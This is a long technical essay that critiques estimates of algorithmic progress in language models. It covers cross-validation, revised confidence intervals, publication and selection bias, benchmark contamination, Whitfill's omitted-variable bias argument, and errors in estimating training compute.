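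The last row excludes transformers, which leaves only 127 models, and its interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that algorithms got worse, so the compute needed for a given loss doubled instead of halving. A halving time just above zero means extremely fast progress, and no progress means an infinite halving time. The interval therefore includes both very rapid improvement and decline, so the data don't establish whether algorithms got better or worse. With an interval this wide, the median of 8.8 months could easily agree with the main result by coincidence.

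### What cross-validation can and cannot settle

Ho and colleagues used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose among 90 specifications, which combined 15 formulas with six strengths of the penalty on large coefficients. For each specification, they removed one language model from the dataset, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred specification explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

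In the preprint by Ho and colleagues, the mean squared error of prediction was 0.049 for the preferred model and 0.063 for the best formula without algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that the formula should include the date. A formula in which progress changes only the scaling exponents did no better than one without progress, but experiments are needed to test whether gains are really equal at all scales.

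Cross-validation is much less informative about where progress happened. The preferred formula, which allows progress in the use of both parameters and data, had an error of 0.0486. A formula with no progress in the use of parameters had an error of 0.0487, and one with no progress in the use of data had 0.0493. All three predict almost equally well, even though the last two attribute the gains to entirely different sources.

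Cross-validation also cannot confirm the halving time. When compute and date rise together, a formula that overstates the effect of the date and understates the effect of compute will still predict a held-out model well, provided that model follows the same trend. Only models far from the trend would expose the mistake, and there are few of those. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a bias that cross-validation would also miss, which arises when developers choose their compute according to a quality of their algorithms that the dataset does not record. The test is probably somewhat too easy as well, because the remaining data often include one or two models from the same paper as the held-out model.

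Two of the arguments that rested on cross-validation are weaker in the revised paper. One is the argument against a formula that uses total compute alone instead of separate terms for parameters and data, and that gives a halving time of only 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues reject this formula partly because, they say, it predicts far worse than every other formula. That was true in the preprint, where its error was 0.72. In the NeurIPS version its error is 0.055, lower than that of either formula without algorithmic progress, but Ho and colleagues still describe its predictions as very poor. The errors of most other formulas changed by only about a tenth, so the drop probably came from a change in how this formula was fitted rather than from the corrected data.

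Ho and colleagues still have a strong theoretical reason to reject the compute-only formula. If total compute is the only input, a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens should do as well as one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. No real model is that extreme, but the ratio of parameters to data in their dataset varies by more than five orders of magnitude. The very short halving time is therefore probably wrong, though the prediction errors are no longer evidence of this.

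The choice of preferred model is also open to argument. In the preprint, a formula with a separate rate of progress for each of the three texts predicted slightly better than the preferred model, with an error of 0.0485 against 0.0486. Ho and colleagues did not choose it because it has more coefficients and does not give a single rate. After the revision the gap was wider, at about 0.042 against 0.048, but they still call the two essentially equal. A single rate is convenient, but the revised results support different rates for different texts.

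### The case for a stable central value

Ho and colleagues argue that their central estimate is robust despite the wide intervals. In the preprint, every specification in the table that kept the full sample gave a median halving time between 7.8 and 9.2 months, whether they added irreducible loss, vocabulary size or correlation within papers. A second method, which calculates how long algorithmic progress takes to reduce the loss as much as doubling compute and splitting it optimally between parameters and data, gave 8.6 months. They also note that their result is similar to estimates for image recognition and reinforcement learning, and that direct comparisons of models with similar losses gave halving times of 6 to 15 months.

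This is reasonable evidence that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice of formula, but weaker evidence that the rate is correct. The specifications share most of their data and all assume steady progress, so a bias from either source would affect every one of them. The optimal-split calculation uses the same fitted coefficients, so it checks little beyond the algebra.

The results also agree less closely after the revision. Medians in the NeurIPS column of the table run from 1.7 to 7.5 months. For the direct comparisons, Ho and colleagues now report 11.7 months at the level of Megatron-LM and 16.6 months at the level of ALiBi, another language model. Both figures are within the pooled interval, as they note, but above the preferred model's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

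Ho has since become more openly doubtful. In his 2026 Epoch AI essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he calls existing estimates incredibly uncertain because they rest on limited observational data and "dubious statistical assumptions".

### From 5–14 months to 2–22 months

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, and the abstract of the NeurIPS version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% one from the same analysis, so the estimate lost even more precision than the two ranges suggest.

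Much of the difference comes from a change in which result the abstract reports. The range of 5 to 14 months belongs to the preferred model alone, while 2 to 22 months comes from pooling many models. A footnote in the revised paper makes it possible to compare like with like, at 95% confidence:

| Median halving time in months (95% interval) | Preprint | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
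| Pooled models | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |

In an appendix to the revised paper, Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. First, they reviewed their data again and fixed the errors they found. They correctly describe the effect as well within the uncertainty they had already reported, but it raised the preferred model's annual factor from 2.7× to 3.9×. Second, they changed how they pooled the models. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of formula and penalty that predicted best, and its table of errors suggests that these covered only about five different formulas. The revised version counts each of 13 formulas once, so it reflects more of the disagreement between them. Ho's later explanation that the interval widened because of updated data is therefore incomplete.

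The headline halving time stayed at roughly eight months after the revision because the abstract now reports the pooled result instead of the preferred model's estimate. The preferred model now gives a halving time of six months.

The paper labels its new interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 90% in the abstract and an appendix, but as 95% in the main results section. The 90% label is correct, because the footnote gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months for the same pooled models alongside the preprint's 95% intervals. The table in Ho's 2026 essay wrongly labels 1.5× to 64× a year as a 95% interval. The 64× figure also comes from rounding 1.7 months up to 2, and the unrounded figure is equivalent to 133× a year. The actual 95% interval is 1.4× to about 10,000× a year.

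The ends of these intervals are especially unreliable when they are estimated from few bootstrap draws. Ho and colleagues used 100 draws for each model, so each end of the preferred model's 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme draws.

The fast end is also impossible as a long-run rate. Halving every 1.7 months from 2014 to 2023 would cut compute requirements by a factor of about 10^19, so a model that took 10^22 FLOP to train with 2014 methods would need fewer than a thousand operations in 2023. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of such short halving times and report them for transparency. Even their central rate implies a 22,000-fold saving over those nine years, while their data show no saving as large as 10,000-fold. They would hardly expect to see one, since early researchers did not train language models with the amount of compute needed to observe it. The slow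 end is much harder to dismiss. A halving time of 22.5 months implies only a 28-fold saving over the same nine years, less than the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition over seven years.

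## Which models and benchmarks enter the samples

Bootstrap intervals cannot reveal how an estimate would change if other models had got into the dataset. A training run becomes a data point only if its developers publish it, report a score on the right benchmark, and disclose its size and training data. It must then pass the researchers' own rules. (Selection starts even earlier, when laboratories decide how much compute a design deserves.)

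For their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues collected about 410 language models from 226 papers. Of these, 370 had a perplexity score, a parameter count, a dataset size and a publication date, but only 231 entered the analysis. In the main text, they attribute the exclusions to missing information, but the appendix's count of 370 means other rules must have removed well over a hundred models.

### Publication

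A publication filter distorts the estimated rate of progress only if it becomes stricter or looser over time. A filter that is equally strict every year makes the published models look better than the average model, but it doesn't change the trend.

Suppose five laboratories each train a model to the same loss in 2015. Because they differ in skill and luck, they use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10^20 FLOP. All five publish, and the geometric mean is 4 × 10^20 FLOP. In 2020, five laboratories reach the same loss with the same spread of compute, so there has been no progress. But reviewers now expect efficient training, and only the two runs that used the least compute are published. Their geometric mean is 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. The published results therefore show a 2.8-fold reduction in compute over five years, or a halving every 40 months. If better algorithms had halved the required compute every 12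 months, the same change in publishing would make the halving time appear to be about nine months.

Publishing only record results causes a different error. Suppose each doubling of compute lowers loss by 0.1. Small runs end at a loss of 3.4, 3.5 or 3.6, and runs with 32 times as much compute end at 2.9, 3.0 or 3.1. If only losses below 3.45 are published, every large run appears but only the luckiest small ones do. The published averages are 3.4 and 3.0, so five doublings of compute seem to lower loss by 0.4 instead of 0.5. Fitting a model to these results then underestimates the effect of compute by 20% and attributes the difference to algorithms. In the rough calculation for the 2024 study, an error of that size shortened the halving time from 8.4 months to about five.

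Some researchers select record results on purpose. For the direct comparisons in their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues kept only models that used less compute than any earlier model in the same capability band. As more models are released, the lowest compute so far can fall but never rise, even without progress. If the compute used by 12 models were scattered at random over a 16-fold range, the lowest value would typically be about a third of the first model's.

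These examples all make progress look too fast, but the filter on language models may have become less strict over time, which would make the estimated rate too low. Early papers on Penn Treebank tended to report a new record. Later ones often present a family of models, such as the 14 in the paper on OPT, Meta's open language models, and the small members of a family rarely set records. The direction of this bias in the 2024 estimate is unknown, because determining it would require the results of unpublished runs.

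### Reporting and disclosure

Researchers who design a model with a benchmark in mind are more likely to report a score on it. According to Ho and colleagues, early models in their dataset often trained only on the benchmark's training text, while most later ones trained on large general collections. A general model uses some of its compute on material that barely improves its WikiText score, so this shift would make progress look too slow. But many large collections include Wikipedia, the source of WikiText, which has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues call the direction of the bias somewhat ambiguous. They reduced their dependence on published scores by testing 25 models themselves.

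The requirement to report perplexity on these texts also leaves mostly small models in the sample. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. This could raise or lower the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, depending on how algorithmic gains vary with scale.

About 40 of the 410 models were excluded because information about their size, data or date was missing. Since this is only a tenth of the models, the bias is probably small for 2012–2023, though nobody knows whether developers who disclosed less were more or less efficient than the rest. Non-disclosure is a far bigger problem for recent closed models.

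### The researchers' own rules

When a paper described several models, Ho and colleagues included another only if it used a different benchmark dataset, had a drastically different size, or used a significantly different algorithm. From papers with ten or more models, they preferred those with the lowest perplexity in their category and left out minor variations. Their limit of three models per paper removed about 50 models according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix.

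In the available check, keeping all the models instead of at most three per paper left the halving time much the same or shortened it. The three-model limit may therefore make progress look slower, if it has any effect. The opposite bias seemed likely because the rule prefers models with low perplexity and papers with many models are mostly recent, so it discards more weak results from later years.

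Ho and colleagues also excluded five types of model because they expected them to scale differently from the rest.

| Excluded type | What is unusual about it | Effect of the exclusion on measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled | A small model learns from a larger model's output | Slower, because the small model's training compute omits the larger model's |
| Pruned or compressed | Developers shrink the model after training | Slower, because the final size understates the compute spent on training |
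| Found by architecture search | A program tries many designs and picks the best | Slower, because the final run omits the compute spent on the search |
| Retrieval | The model looks up passages in a store of text | Probably slower, because most such models are recent |
| Cache | The model favours words it has just seen in the test text | Unknown; faster if most such models are early |

Including the models in the first three rows would count savings that depend on unrecorded compute, so excluding them mostly prevents an overestimate. The case for excluding retrieval is weaker, because retrieval is a real improvement in method and leaving it out probably understates progress a little.

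The equivalent rules for image models select more explicitly for success. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu kept at most three of the top models from each paper. They too excluded models designed by architecture search. That rule would remove EfficientNet-b0, the last and most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's series, but the halving time hardly depends on it.

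### Changes in how researchers measure perplexity

Even on a fixed text, a perplexity from 2013 and one from 2022 may not be comparable. Ho and colleagues list several changes that could have lowered scores without a better algorithm:

- Splitting text into sub-word pieces instead of whole words cut the perplexity of one LSTM by about 30%.
- Reversing the traces of word-level tokenisation in WikiText-103 improved perplexity by about 10%.
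- Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size took a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 8.27 to 5.59.
- Longer contexts, which let a model see more of the preceding text, may have lowered loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

At least one change works in the opposite direction. Evaluators of large models often move through the test text in bigger steps to save compute, which can raise perplexity by about 10%.

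Ho and colleagues reply that, by their main estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, and they find it implausible that evaluation procedures alone improved scores by that much every year. This is a convincing argument that some progress is real. A single switch to sub-words that lowers perplexity by 30% equals only 3.4 years of measured progress, and the dataset covers eleven years. The actual effect is smaller, because most models tested on a given text had vocabularies of similar size, and adding vocabulary size to the formula barely changed the halving time in the preprint.

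The reply is much less convincing on whether the rate is accurate. If longer contexts account for 10% of the measured algorithmic gain, removing them lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to 9.3. If they account for 60%, the halving time becomes 21 months, which means progress of 1.5× a year instead of 2.7×. Ho and colleagues would not remove longer contexts, because they regard them as largely a result of better algorithms. That is reasonable for measuring overall progress, but part of the measured rate then comes from models being able to read more text at once.

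These studies count better data as algorithmic progress, but the gains from adding Wikipedia to training data are harder to defend as general progress because they are largest on tests made from Wikipedia, such as WikiText. The distortion is probably greatest around 2019. GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training data, which made its WikiText score worse than it could have been and gave later models an easier score to beat.

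### Training aimed at the test

Several recent estimates use question-and-answer benchmarks, which developers can prepare models for much more directly than they can for perplexity. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 open base models (models not yet refined for chat) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones.

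They then gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved far more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar tasks.

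Two further experiments support this explanation. Older models given extra training on the test task outscored untouched copies by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the lead that newer models had shown. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, newer models had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. They had a large lead when the same questions were put in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This difference points to practice with the format rather than memorisation of the questions, since only the format changed.

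A small gain in score can look like a large saving in compute. If, for illustration, accuracy rose by 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 7-point lead would look like a 2.2-fold saving. After the adjustment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models improved only modestly on the best performance available for a given amount of compute.

Whether to remove this gain depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Practice on the task does reduce the compute needed for a given MMLU score, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider it cheating. But the practice takes very little compute, and developers could have given it to the older models too. An estimate meant to describe general capability should therefore leave out most of the gain. The size of the correction is uncertain because it depends on the practice data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task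 familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can produce substantially different scores.

### Leaked test questions

Contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, is a more serious fault. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. The experimenters let each model keep writing after it answered a question, then checked whether it reproduced other test questions and answers that were not in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

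Marking every leaked question wrong lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. A model might have answered many leaked questions correctly anyway, so these losses do not measure how much contamination inflated the scores. The reported percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions with no detected leak and 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the figures were 97% and 99%. The inflation could therefore be far below ERNIE's 16.6-point loss. It could also be larger than these differences suggest, because the leak test required word-for-word reproduction and may have missed questions the model had seen.

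Contamination biases a trend only if it raises the scores of old and new models by different amounts. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that contamination has grown. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, an automated judge found that the coding agent Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. But in 2020, GPT-3's developers had already flagged more than 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated. If contamination adds five points more to the scores of new models than to those of models from two years earlier, and accuracy again rises 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, contamination multiplies the estimated annual factor by 1.3.

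*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) suggests that, even without exact copies of test items in the training data, some benchmark gains may come from interpolation within an ever larger training corpus rather than from more general ability. It describes the gains as partly shallow but not illusory, and the contamination as probably accidental. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, whose developers were unusually open about their training process. Similar contamination would be harder to find in less open models.

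### The choice of benchmark

Even a clean benchmark measures progress only in what it tests. The 2024 study uses three text benchmarks, but two of them, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, come from Wikipedia and share the same test set. None of the three measures whether a model can solve a problem.

Different abilities can show very different trends. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, but notes that its measurements are biased by the small number of benchmarks and possible contamination. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested the same idea on obscure facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a fixed number of parameters rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is not significantly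 different from zero, while the Densing Law trend would imply a rise of about 15 points a year.

This result probably overstates the contrast somewhat. Li dropped questions that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours questions where size matters. He also measured recall per parameter, not per unit of compute. But developers now tend to train a model of a given size on more text than they used to, so flat recall per parameter is not evidence that the compute needed to learn obscure facts has fallen. The estimated rate of progress on a benchmark that mixes reasoning and factual recall will therefore depend on the proportion of each.

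## When better algorithms and larger compute budgets go together

Laboratories often decide how much compute to give a design after seeing how well it does in small experiments, so even a dataset of every model trained would contain some selection. In an August 2025 note, Whitfill shows how this choice can bias a fitted rate of progress in either direction, and warns that almost all estimates from observational data have the same weakness.

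Ho and colleagues' 2024 study assumes that algorithms are equally good everywhere at a given date. Whitfill objects to this assumption, which would put a university group level with Anthropic or xAI. Later data suggest that the differences are large. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the ten main developers in their dataset. Even after allowing for compute, release period and developer, they found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute than one at the 90th to perform equally well. Some of that gap probably reflects specialised tuning rather than better general methods.

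Differences in algorithm quality between laboratories bias the estimates when laboratories with better algorithms also tend to use either more or less compute than others in the same year. If these differences were unrelated to compute, they would only add scatter.

### The missing term

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill leaves out irreducible loss and assumes models so large that only the amount of training data limits them. One term of the scaling law remains, and taking logarithms gives

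ln L = ln B − β ln D − s·t − β·ε

As before, β is the scaling exponent for data, s is the year coefficient and t is the date in years. The variable ε measures how much better a model's algorithms are than is typical for its date. If ε is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the model gets twice as much out of its data as is typical. The true rate of progress is s/β. Nobody records ε, so researchers fit the equation without its last term. Their estimates of the other coefficients then include part of the effect of ε, which is called omitted-variable bias.

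Suppose laboratory B trains on four times as much data as laboratory A in the same year, and its algorithms need half as much data to reach the same loss. B then reaches the loss that A's algorithms would reach with eight times A's data. The fit attributes three doublings' worth of improvement to two doublings of data, so the estimated exponent is 1.5 times its true value.

The inflated exponent also distorts the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose that data and algorithmic efficiency both double every year. At the true exponent, the yearly fall in loss equals the effect of two doublings of data, but at the inflated exponent it looks like only 1.33 doublings. Growth in data accounts for one doubling, which leaves a third of a doubling for algorithms. The estimate would then be that algorithmic progress halves the data needed to reach a given loss every three years, when it actually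 does so every year. If B's algorithms were half as good as A's instead, the fitted exponent would be half its true value. The same yearly fall in loss would look like four doublings, which would leave three for algorithms, or a halving every four months.

The general case follows from the formulas in Whitfill's proof. Let g be the average yearly growth in ln D, and let k be the amount by which ε tends to rise when ln D is one unit above its trend. (In the example, k is 0.5 or −0.5.) Then, in a large sample,

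fitted exponent = β(1 + k)

fitted rate + g = (true rate + g) ÷ (1 + k)

By Whitfill's theorem, the bias in the rate has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. A positive covariance, meaning the two tend to be high together, makes measured progress too slow, and a negative one makes it too fast. The theorem holds when datasets are growing over time, more data lowers the loss, algorithms are improving, and the covariance is greater than minus the variance of ln D around its trend.

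The last condition holds exactly when 1 + k is positive. It would fail if every laboratory in a given year used just enough data to reach the same loss. Laboratories with better algorithms would use proportionally less data, so data would seem to have no effect on loss. The fitted exponent would be zero and the fitted rate infinite.

### How laboratories choose

Whitfill's argument for a positive correlation is that firms with the largest datasets tend to have the best algorithms, since skill in data engineering tends to accompany skill in algorithms. The compute needed for research also suggests a positive correlation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimates the computing resources behind innovations used in open frontier models, notes that researchers have to run experiments to develop and validate new algorithms, and a laboratory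 with more chips can run more experiments. Scale-dependent innovations, to which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the measured progress, can also create a positive correlation, because the laboratory with the larger training run may gain more from them even when all laboratories use the same method.

The argument for a negative correlation is that better algorithms reduce the need for scale. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the better model with a modest dataset, even though xAI uses a massive one. If Anthropic only wants to lead, it has no reason to scale further.

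The scaling law alone does not determine whether a laboratory with better algorithms will buy more data or less, because doubling the data doubles effective data whether the algorithms are good or bad. The laboratory will buy more if each further doubling is worth more to whoever is already ahead, as it might be in a market where the best model earns most of the revenue, and less if a further doubling is worth less once the model is good enough. Both kinds of laboratory probably exist, and their proportions may have changed between 2012 and 2023.

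### How large the bias could be

Whitfill ran a simulation using the actual dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the exponent to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, about half the rate Ho and colleagues found for data efficiency. He then gave each model a random ε with a chosen correlation with ln D, fitted the equation without ε, and repeated this 1,000 times for each correlation. The percentages are logarithmic rates, which are also shown in the table as annual factors and halving times.

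| Correlation between ε and ln D | Measured progress | Annual factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.5% a year | 1.2× | 50 months |
| None (true rate) | 45% a year | 1.6× | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 93% a year | 2.5× | 9 months |

A moderate correlation is enough to make progress look nearly three times slower or twice as fast. Whitfill cautions against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much algorithms differ between laboratories. He set the standard deviation of ε to half the average progress accumulated since the reference date, and a smaller spread would produce less bias.

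### The factor of nine

The simulation does not show how strong the real correlation is. Whitfill gets a rough indication by comparing two values of the data exponent. Experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and a 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues, put it at around 0.37. These experiments keep the algorithm fixed, so selection cannot bias them. Ho and colleagues fitted a value of 0.04 to historical models. The rate of progress is the year coefficient divided by this exponent, so if the true exponent is about nine times the fitted one, the rate is about nine times lower.

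The factor of nine applies to the logarithmic rate of progress. Progress of 3× a year is a logarithmic rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Dividing that by nine gives 0.12, or about 1.13× a year, and the time it takes compute requirements to halve rises from 7.6 months to 68 months. Dividing the annual factor itself by nine would give 0.33×, which would mean that compute requirements tripled every year.

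Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. His own proof also casts doubt on it, because the proof shows that selection biases both the exponent and the fitted year coefficient, and the division corrects only the exponent. Correcting both gives an implausible answer. The simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew by roughly 2.6× a year, so g is about 0.95. The fitted rate for data efficiency is 0.90. If selection explained the whole gap between 0.37 and 0.04, 1 + k would be 0.11, and the second formula would give a true rate of about −0.75. That would mean algorithms got so much worse that the data needed for a given loss doubled every 11 months.

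The observed yearly fall in loss limits how large the true exponent can be. If it were 0.37, the growth in datasets alone would have lowered loss nearly five times as fast as it actually fell. Unless algorithms got worse, the exponent can be at most about 0.08, twice the fitted value. This limit is approximate because it comes from Whitfill's simplified equation, which ignores model size. Even so, selection can explain only a small part of the ninefold gap between the fitted value and 0.37.

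A small bias in the exponent changes the estimated rate more than simple division suggests. If the true exponent is 0.05 instead of 0.04, division would lower the rate from 0.90 to 0.72, but the full correction lowers it to 0.53. The halving time for data then rises from 9 months to 16.

Most of the gap must have another cause, and Ho and colleagues point to the range of compute in their data. They plotted their fitted law alongside those of Hoffmann and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose exponent for compute is only about 0.048. The curves diverge below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22, but have similar slopes in between. Most of the models in the dataset fall in or near that middle range, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the exponents are large or small. This explanation is convincing, and it means that exponents of 0.37 and 0.04 can describe nearly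 the same curve over that range.

The irreducible loss, E, helps to explain why the 2024 study's exponents are lower than those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents apply only to the part of the loss that scaling can remove, while the 2024 study's preferred formula omits E, so its exponents apply to the whole loss. If, for illustration, 1.7 of a total loss of 3.0 were irreducible, an exponent of 0.37 for the rest would look like 0.16 for the whole. Omitting E shrinks the year coefficient in about the same proportion, so the ratio s/β, and therefore the estimated rate of progress, barely changes. A low exponent alone is not a sign that the estimated rate is too high.

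Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding E to the formula left their exponents almost unchanged. But they estimated E at essentially zero for WikiText-103, with an upper limit of 0.25. Even at that limit, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.3, a perfect model could predict English text almost with certainty. They therefore didn't test a realistic value of E, and they acknowledge that they couldn't estimate it well from their data. Random error in recorded training compute can also lower a fitted exponent.

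### Evidence on the sign

The closest later test, in a study by Mertens and colleagues, had mixed results. The study estimated that all the major developers were more efficient than small ones, by factors from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for the most efficient. Major developers generally have more compute, so this suggests a positive correlation between compute and efficiency, although the estimates for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not individually significant. The study also compared each developer's efficiency factor with the size of its models relative to others released in the same period. Developers whose models used ten times more compute had a factor 6.6 points lower, which suggests a negative correlation, but this result was not significant either.

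Both comparisons are subject to Whitfill's problem. Mertens and colleagues calculated efficiency from an ordinary regression of model scores on compute, date and developer. The part of a score that such a regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with compute by construction, even if the true ε is correlated with it. The developer factors depend on the regression's estimate of the effect of compute, which is unstable. Among major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 for the smaller half of models and by 0.47 for the larger half. If one slope for all models overstates what large models gain from compute, developers of large models will look less efficient than they are. The sign of the correlation between ε and compute is still unknown.

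### Separating compute from algorithms

One remedy is to estimate the effect of compute only from models with the same training recipe, as Ho and colleagues did with the three Llama families in their 2025 benchmark study. This keeps the correlation between compute and ε from biasing the slope, but it assumes that Meta's slope holds for other developers' models. It also makes the estimate noisier. The slope for Llama 3.1 was at least a third lower than for the other two families, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference.

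Comparing family slopes with the slope across all models could also show whether the correlation is positive or negative. If the slope across all models were steeper than the family slopes after controlling for release date, better algorithms would probably go with larger budgets. The study's all-models variant does not control for release date, so it cannot be used for this comparison.

Whitfill suggests random assignment as a cleaner solution. Researchers would select old and new designs, including some that looked unpromising in small trials, and train each at randomly chosen compute budgets. Compute would then be unrelated to the quality of the algorithm. This would be affordable only for small models, unless a laboratory were willing to spend frontier-scale budgets on designs it expected to fail.

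He also suggests using an instrument, which is something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but affects the model's loss in no other way. A long chip shortage might not qualify, because it would also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory could run and so might worsen its algorithms. A better instrument would be an unexpected delay or power failure that cut a training run short after the design was final. But a run that stops before its planned learning-rate decline usually ends with a higher loss than one planned to be short, which would exaggerate the effect of compute. A formula with separate terms for parameters and data would need at least two such instruments, with enough affected models in each year to compare.

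## Errors in recorded training compute

A fitted rate of algorithmic progress also depends on how accurately researchers know each model's training compute. Developers often do not report this figure, and it was missing from most of the papers behind the 124 image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, so Erdil and Besiroglu relied on estimates. To estimate compute, researchers can count the operations that training must have taken or multiply the time the chips ran by their speed. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* traces both methods to a 2018 analysis by OpenAI.

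### Counting operations

When a network processes an example, such as a token or an image, it performs about two operations for each connection between its units. This is the forward pass. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, so

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × examples × epochs

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, uses this method to estimate the training compute of the 213-million-parameter transformer of 2017. A forward pass takes about 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, and training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying these three numbers, then tripling the result, gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

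The example appears to use the wrong input size for the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. It uses 64 numbers, although each token is a list of 1,024. With 1,024, the same formula gives 9.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a third more. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an earlier guide, contains a larger error. It works through an imaginary network that reads sequences of images, and puts one of the layers at 10^12 operations per image. The formula in the guide's table gives 1.6 × 10^8, which would make the network's total about 700 times smaller.

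### Multiplying chip time by speed

The hardware method needs no details of the network:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, and a utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve) of 30%. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak speed and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

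Both the number format and the utilisation in that example are guesses. The guide recommends assuming 30% utilisation for large language models and 40% for other networks, but the values it collects include 25% for GPT-3, 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and 30% to 75% in Epoch's own tests of image networks on single chips. One forecasting report it cites assumes 10% for developers who do not optimise hard. A researcher who assumes 30% would underestimate LaMDA's compute by a factor of 1.9 and overestimate the compute of a run at 10% utilisation by a factor of three. The number format can matter more. MedBERT's developers did not report the format they used to train this medical language model, so its compute is uncertain by a factor of about four.

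If a paper does not name the chip, the guide recommends using the average peak speed of the chips used in that year's papers. These averages come from only 35 publications, and the one for 32-bit arithmetic jumps from 9.4 trillion operations per second in 2018 to 67.9 trillion in 2019. If two papers described identical training runs on unnamed chips, one published in December 2018 and the other in January 2019, their recorded compute would differ by a factor of about seven.

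### How large the errors are

For the few models with enough information to use both methods, Epoch AI found that the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. This is reassuring for well-documented models, but they are the easy cases. Epoch's database also rates its confidence in each entry, and each rating stands for a 90% interval:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way. The developer reported the figures, or researchers had to guess little more than utilisation.
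- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. MedBERT is an example.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. GPT-4 is in this group because its estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

An unknown number of epochs can cause larger errors than any of these. If a developer trained for 100 epochs and the researcher assumes one, recorded compute is 100 times too low. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues calculated missing epoch counts where they could, by dividing the tokens processed in training by the size of the dataset. About 90 models still had no epoch count.

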